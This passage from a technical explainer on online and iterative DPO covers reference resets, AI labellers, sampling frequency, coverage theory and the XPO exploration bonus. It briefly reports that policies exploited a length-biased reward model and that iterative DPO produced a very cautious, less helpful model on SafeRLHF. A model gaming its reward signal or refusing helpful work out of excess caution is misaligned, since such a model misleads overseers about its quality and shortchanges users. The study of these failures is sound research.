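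Guo and colleagues found that online DPO with a frozen reward model as the labeller won fewer than 30 per cent of comparisons against online DPO with PaLM 2-L, a large language model, as the labeller. They suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy changed. It may also have been a worse judge from the start, because it had only learned to imitate an AI judge's labels.

Better judges cost more to run, a problem that also arises outside DPO. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trains Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert judge. The paper treats training directly on the expert's scores as an upper limit on performance that is too expensive in practice. It instead uses Haiku 4.5 as a cheaper scorer, guided by written feedback from the expert.

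### Resetting the reference policy: one pair over several rounds

Replacing the reference policy between rounds changes what DPO can correct. In the earlier pair, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 20 nats, but 70 per cent of raters prefer the chosen one. At a beta of 0.1, the exact optimum adds 8.5 nats to the reference margin. The table gives the policy margin if every round reaches its exact optimum.

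| After round | Reference replaced each round | Reference fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 1 | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| 2 | −3.1 | −11.5 |
| 3 | +5.4 | −11.5 |
| 10 | +64.7 | −11.5 |

The third round corrects the ranking if the developer resets the reference policy, but no number of rounds corrects it if the reference policy stays fixed, because each round then has the same optimum. New samples therefore don't remove the effect of a negative reference margin unless the developer also resets the reference policy or lowers beta.

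The last row shows how resets overstate the raters' preference. By the third round, the model's total change from the original reference policy corresponds to 93 per cent agreement among raters, and by the tenth, to 99.98 per cent. The raters still agree only 70 per cent of the time, but each reset counts their preference again. As with TR-DPO, if each round is solved exactly, resetting has the same effect as dividing beta by the number of rounds, so the policy eventually puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* therefore advises against resetting the reference policy in on-policy DPO.

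Resets also compound the labeller's errors. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the labeller picks the longer one 55 per cent of the time. At a beta of 0.1, one round makes the longer answer 2 nats more likely relative to the shorter one. Ten rounds with resets add 20 nats, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by nearly 500 million. With a fixed reference policy, the same bias adds only 2 nats in total.

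The paper tested the problem with REBEL, which uses the same squared loss as reward-model distillation but resets the reference policy each round. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL's length-corrected win rate peaked at 43.8 per cent in the third round and fell to 42.9 in the fifth. A modified version subtracts part of the implicit reward that the policy has already gained, so that resets count the same reward less often. Its win rate rose throughout and reached 44.1 per cent. These results fit the theory, but differences of about a point are weak evidence.

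The table simplifies real training in two ways. It assumes that raters sometimes disagree, but a reward model or an answer checker often gives the same label every time. The exact optimum is then infinitely far away, and the number of training steps limits how far the policy moves in each round. The table also assumes that both responses appear in the data in every round, which may never happen if the model almost never writes the better one.

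### When online DPO becomes reinforcement learning

Suppose the developer resets the reference policy at every step. As after a hard update in TR-DPO, every pair then has a weight of one half. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that a response beats another sample from the same model. Averaged over pairs, the update direction is

$$2\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

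This is the simplest policy-gradient method, with the response's win rate as its reward. The KL penalty has disappeared, and beta only scales the step.

Online DPO with a fixed reference policy takes the same first step. Margins relative to the reference then grow for the kinds of response that training has already favoured. This shrinks the gradient weights and starts to limit further updates to the model.

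### Online AI feedback compared with human labels

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small language model, with PaLM 2-L as the labeller. Their offline DPO runs used existing human preference datasets. On summaries of Reddit posts, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

Human raters then compared the best model from each method.

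| Task | Online DPO preferred | Tie | Offline DPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

In a comparison of summaries from online DPO, offline DPO and two reinforcement learning baselines, raters chose online DPO 58 per cent of the time. They chose the other three methods 16 per cent of the time combined, and the rest were ties. Online DPO wrote much longer summaries, which raters often prefer, but its summaries also scored higher than others of the same length.

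These comparisons changed the labels as well as the responses, since offline DPO used human labels and online DPO used labels from PaLM 2-L. Guo and colleagues also tried smaller labellers on the summary task, with Gemini Pro as judge. Online DPO won 82 per cent of comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L labelled the pairs, 47 per cent with the smaller PaLM 2-S, and 36 per cent with PaLM 2-XS. Fresh samples were therefore not enough to beat offline training on human labels. Even so, online DPO with PaLM 2-XS, a labeller as small as the policy, produced a model that beat the starting model 82 per cent of the time.

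On helpful dialogue, PaLM 2-S won 59 per cent of comparisons with offline DPO when trained with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS, and 89 per cent when trained with labels from PaLM 2-L. Judging responses may be easier than writing them on this task, an argument Swamy and colleagues use to explain the advantage of reward models.

Some of the gain from a strong labeller might be available without preference training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* examines pipelines that first fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers and then train it on a critic's preferences. It attributes the gains from the second stage almost entirely to the common practice of using a teacher that is weaker than the critic. Guo and colleagues used PaLM 2-L only to label responses, so their experiments don't show how well PaLM 2-XS would have done if it had only been fine-tuned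 on PaLM 2-L's answers.

### How fresh the samples need to be

The 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues gives cleaner evidence about the effect of new samples, because its offline and online runs used the same labeller. The offline pairs came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting model for training, so the experiment tests mismatch that grows during training, not mismatch caused by data from another source.

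For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the correct one. The chosen response was a random correct solution, and the rejected response was a random incorrect one. Training skipped problems whose samples were all correct or all wrong. For chat, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts from real users, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair.

The comparison also included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and scores on two chat tests.

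| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Sampling copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Every step (online DPO) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the sampling copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling of on-policy data does no harm. Updating less often also saves time, because many machines can generate the responses for the next 100 steps in parallel. Chat needed more frequent updates, perhaps because its prompt set was so small that 100 steps covered every prompt about three times.

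In the mathematics experiments, the semi-online and online runs replaced both the reference policy and the sampling copy, while offline DPO kept the original reference policy. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from replacing the reference policy, which also helped with fixed data in the TR-DPO experiments. In the chat experiments, every run kept the original reference policy, so the gain there must come from new samples and their labels.

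The similar results of online DPO and GRPO in mathematics are less surprising after working out the update. If the reference policy is reset at every step and the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the average DPO update on a pair for that problem is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The version of GRPO that Lanchantin and colleagues used follows the gradient of $p$ itself, apart from a small KL penalty. Both methods raise the probability of a correct answer and differ mainly in how they weight easy and hard problems.

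Likelihood displacement also seems to have been mild in mathematics. The chosen responses' log-probabilities didn't fall much, and adding a supervised fine-tuning term didn't help.

### Collapse and exploited labellers

In mathematics, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses when the original reference policy was kept rather than reset, and its accuracy fell. Short solutions were more often correct early in training, and later training seems to have exaggerated this pattern. The theoretical warning against resets therefore does not imply that a fixed reference policy will be stable in practice. Resets may also do less harm when a reliable answer checker is available, since the developer wants the model to concentrate probability on correct answers.

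In chat, by contrast, responses grew longer during online training because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, but they accept that some exploitation of the reward model may remain. The size of the AlpacaEval gain also depends on the judge. Online DPO's win rate was 83.1 per cent with the older GPT-4 judge and 62.8 per cent with GPT-4o.

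Online training can also damage skills that the labeller doesn't test. Training on chat alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. In a model trained first on mathematics and then on chat, it fell from 58.7 to 33.3 per cent. These runs kept the original reference policy, but a beta of 0.01 kept the model only weakly tied to it. Training on both tasks together, each with its own labeller, gave 57.3 per cent on MATH-500 and a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate than training on chat alone.

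Online training can also make the model's samples too similar. On mathematics tasks, the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell sharply in every online and semi-online run. When samples are nearly identical, the model can learn little from a pair, and more problems have only correct or only incorrect answers. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss to keep entropy up but found no setting that worked reliably.

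### Why each round can improve the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* offers a theory of why fresh samples help, even without resets. It assumes that a list of fixed features describes each response and that the policy has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the weights to learn. The target is the policy that is optimal for the original objective, with weights $\theta^*$.

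The learner can learn about a feature from a pair of responses only if the responses differ in it, so coverage is measured by how much the features vary. The coverage constant of a sampling policy is the smallest $C$ such that no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the target policy as under the sampling policy. A constant of 1 means the features vary at least as much under the sampling policy as under the target policy, and a large constant means important differences rarely appear in the data.

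Let $r_k$ be the distance between the learned weights and the target before a round, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$ of the target. With $n$ new pairs, the distance after the round satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \frac{c\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

where $c$ collects constants and logarithms. A policy closer to the target has better coverage, so its next batch is more informative and brings it closer still.

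To compute the numbers below, we treat this bound as exact and set coverage to its general upper limit, $C(r) = e^{2r}$. The starting distance is 4, and each batch is just large enough for the first round to halve that distance.

| Round | Coverage constant during sampling | Distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,981 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.038 |

In offline training, coverage stays at the first row's value no matter how many pairs are collected. Four batches from the starting policy would give a distance of 1.0, and reaching 0.038 would take about 2,700 batches.

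The general result compares the number of labelled pairs needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target weights. Writing $C$ for the coverage constant at the largest distance $R$ that the theory allows, and ignoring constants and some logarithms, the requirements are

$$\text{offline: at least } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{on-policy: at most } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

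In on-policy DPO, only the term that depends on coverage grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A separate term grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ because each label is noisy. If $C$ is a million and $R$ is 10, reaching an error of 0.1 takes at least 100 million pairs offline and about 4.6 million on-policy. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes at least a trillion pairs offline and about 100 million on-policy.

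The offline bound applies to any method that learns only from labelled pairs generated by the starting policy, including one that trains a reward model first. It is a worst-case result, based on a starting policy that rarely generates some responses that the target policy makes likely. If the pairs come from another model, that model's coverage replaces $C$. Pairs from a distant source can therefore be more useful than pairs from the starting policy if the source covers the target better, which fits the experiments where pairs from a stronger model helped.

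On-policy DPO still starts with poor coverage, so the first batch needs on the order of $C$ pairs. With fewer, the first update may not improve the policy. Under a further condition on how fast coverage improves, later batches can shrink until a large final one, so it may help to collect most labels early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

The assumptions are strong. They include fixed features, whereas training changes a neural network's representations. They also require the policy class to contain the target, every round to minimize its loss exactly, and labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. If the labeller is biased, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead. The constants also grow quickly unless beta is small compared with $1/R$, which amounts to assuming that rewards are bounded.

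The paper's experiments support the general prediction but don't measure these rates. Researchers used five rounds of on-policy DPO to train Pythia-1.4B to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model labelling the preference pairs. They compared this with offline DPO that made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Across five runs, on-policy DPO improved clearly more, while offline DPO levelled off early and then got worse.

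In chat, three on-policy rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0 per cent to 39.8, then 43.2, then 45.4. Offline DPO reached 41.3 per cent after three passes, between the first and second on-policy rounds. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed level or rose slightly with both methods, unlike in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only training.

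The theory also predicts faster learning from a reward model's score differences than from binary labels, because score differences lack the randomness of binary labels. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) also replaces an AI judge's binary preferences with reward scores. In the chat experiment, however, the best on-policy method that directly used score differences reached 44.1 per cent after five rounds, slightly below on-policy DPO after three.

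### Repeated rounds on safety, dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues ran iterative DPO with resets on tasks where they had also tuned PPO carefully. On SafeRLHF, they started from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, sampled new responses from it and labelled them with a learned reward model.

| Method | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
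| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety after two rounds but stayed far behind on helpfulness. The preference labels put safety first, so a very cautious model could satisfy them at the expense of helpfulness. But PPO also learned from a reward model and became more helpful, so the labels can't fully explain the gap.

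On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, iterative DPO came closer to PPO than offline DPO did. A separate reward model gave average scores of 0.611 for offline DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO to iterative DPO in 36 per cent of comparisons and iterative DPO in 28 per cent, and the rest were ties.

Iterative DPO did much worse on programming, although test cases provided almost perfect labels. On APPS, it made Code Llama worse at all three sizes. The 34-billion-parameter model's share of introductory problems solved within five attempts fell from 38.6 to 34.2 per cent, while PPO raised it to 44.4. On CodeContests, a harder collection of competition problems, Xu and colleagues let the same model generate 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten of them.

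| Method | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

The offline pairs came from the correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. After one pass over them, the model often wrote meaningless snippets of code. Further rounds of DPO recovered only a little of the lost performance.

The failure on APPS may be partly due to how Xu and colleagues built the preference pairs. They sampled five programs per problem and, if none was correct, used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. Before DPO, the 34-billion-parameter model solved only 3.9 per cent of competition-level test problems within five attempts. If the training problems were similarly hard, about 96 per cent of those at this level needed a solution from the dataset. Most pairs at this level would then have combined a chosen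 response far from the reference policy with a rejected response sampled from the model. This combination worked badly in some of Yan and colleagues' tests.

Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, and their model could already solve nearly half of MATH-500. They also updated the sampling copy much more often. Their results show that DPO with an automatic checker can match reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics. Nobody has repeated the programming experiments with their procedure, so it's unclear how much the foreign solutions, the infrequent updates and the difficulty of the problems each contributed.

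### Good responses that the model never samples

A labeller can only reward responses that it sees. Suppose the two responses in the earlier example with a 20-nat error are the only ones possible. The model would then write the better one about twice in a billion samples, so roughly one pair in 240 million would include it. In practice, training would never reach the third round in the table, where the ranking flips.

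Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can fail for this reason. Their example also has two responses, and the reference policy rarely writes the better one. For any beta below about 0.087, there is a reference policy with which online DPO can stay well short of the best policy for at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of one pair each. At a beta of 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds. The same holds for iterative and offline DPO.

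A smaller beta makes the problem worse because the optimal policy then puts more probability on high-reward responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The better one has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and the other has a reward of 0. At a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy produces the better response only about 2 per cent of the time. At a beta of 0.01, it produces it practically always. But it takes about 500,000 sampled pairs on average to get one that includes the better response. Until then, both responses in every pair are identical, so the DPO gradient is zero.

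PPO would have the same difficulty, since it also learns only from responses the policy generates. This problem is separate from the mismatch between a policy and an old dataset, and on-policy sampling does not solve it.

Xie and colleagues propose an exploration bonus. Their method, XPO, samples one response from the current model and one, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. It then minimizes the DPO loss over all pairs collected so far plus

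$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

This term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy typically writes, which pushes the model towards ones it has not tried. In the example, all the early pairs are ties, so only the bonus changes the model, which soon samples the rare response. Training with the DPO loss then keeps that response likely if the labeller prefers it, and lowers its probability again if not.

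The bonus is a form of optimism, a standard reinforcement learning approach that treats untested options as good until evidence shows otherwise. In DPO's derivation, a response's reward minus its implicit reward equals the value of the prompt. Lowering the log-probability of a response with a known reward therefore raises the prompt value implied by the policy, as if better responses existed.

With the bonus, the number of pairs needed depends on how well the best possible data distribution could cover all the policies under consideration, and no longer grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. The constant that measures this coverage is at most 2 when there are only two possible responses, no matter how rarely the reference policy writes one of them. It also matters that one response in each pair is sampled from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues find that sampling both from the current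 model can prevent adequate exploration when $\beta$ is small.

The guarantee is less reassuring for language models. If each response were unrelated to all others, the coverage constant could be as large as the number of possible responses, and the bonus does not indicate which untried responses are worth testing. XPO needs responses to share structure, so that a label on one provides information about many others. Its objective is also non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimize as beta shrinks. In a first experiment with language models, XPO matched DPO variants without deliberate exploration while using significantly less preference data.

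*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* instead suggests drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution designed to make the features vary as much as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. Developers can generate the second half, which is off-policy, before training begins. But designing that distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and the paper doesn't test the method on a language model.

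Ordinary online DPO can still reach some responses that the starting model almost never writes, if intermediate responses earn progressively higher rewards. In Tajwar and colleagues' task where shorter responses earned more reward, on-policy training could first favour slightly shorter responses, then sample even shorter ones in later rounds. A competition programming problem with a pass-or-fail test has no intermediate rewards, so all the model's programs score the same until it writes a correct one.
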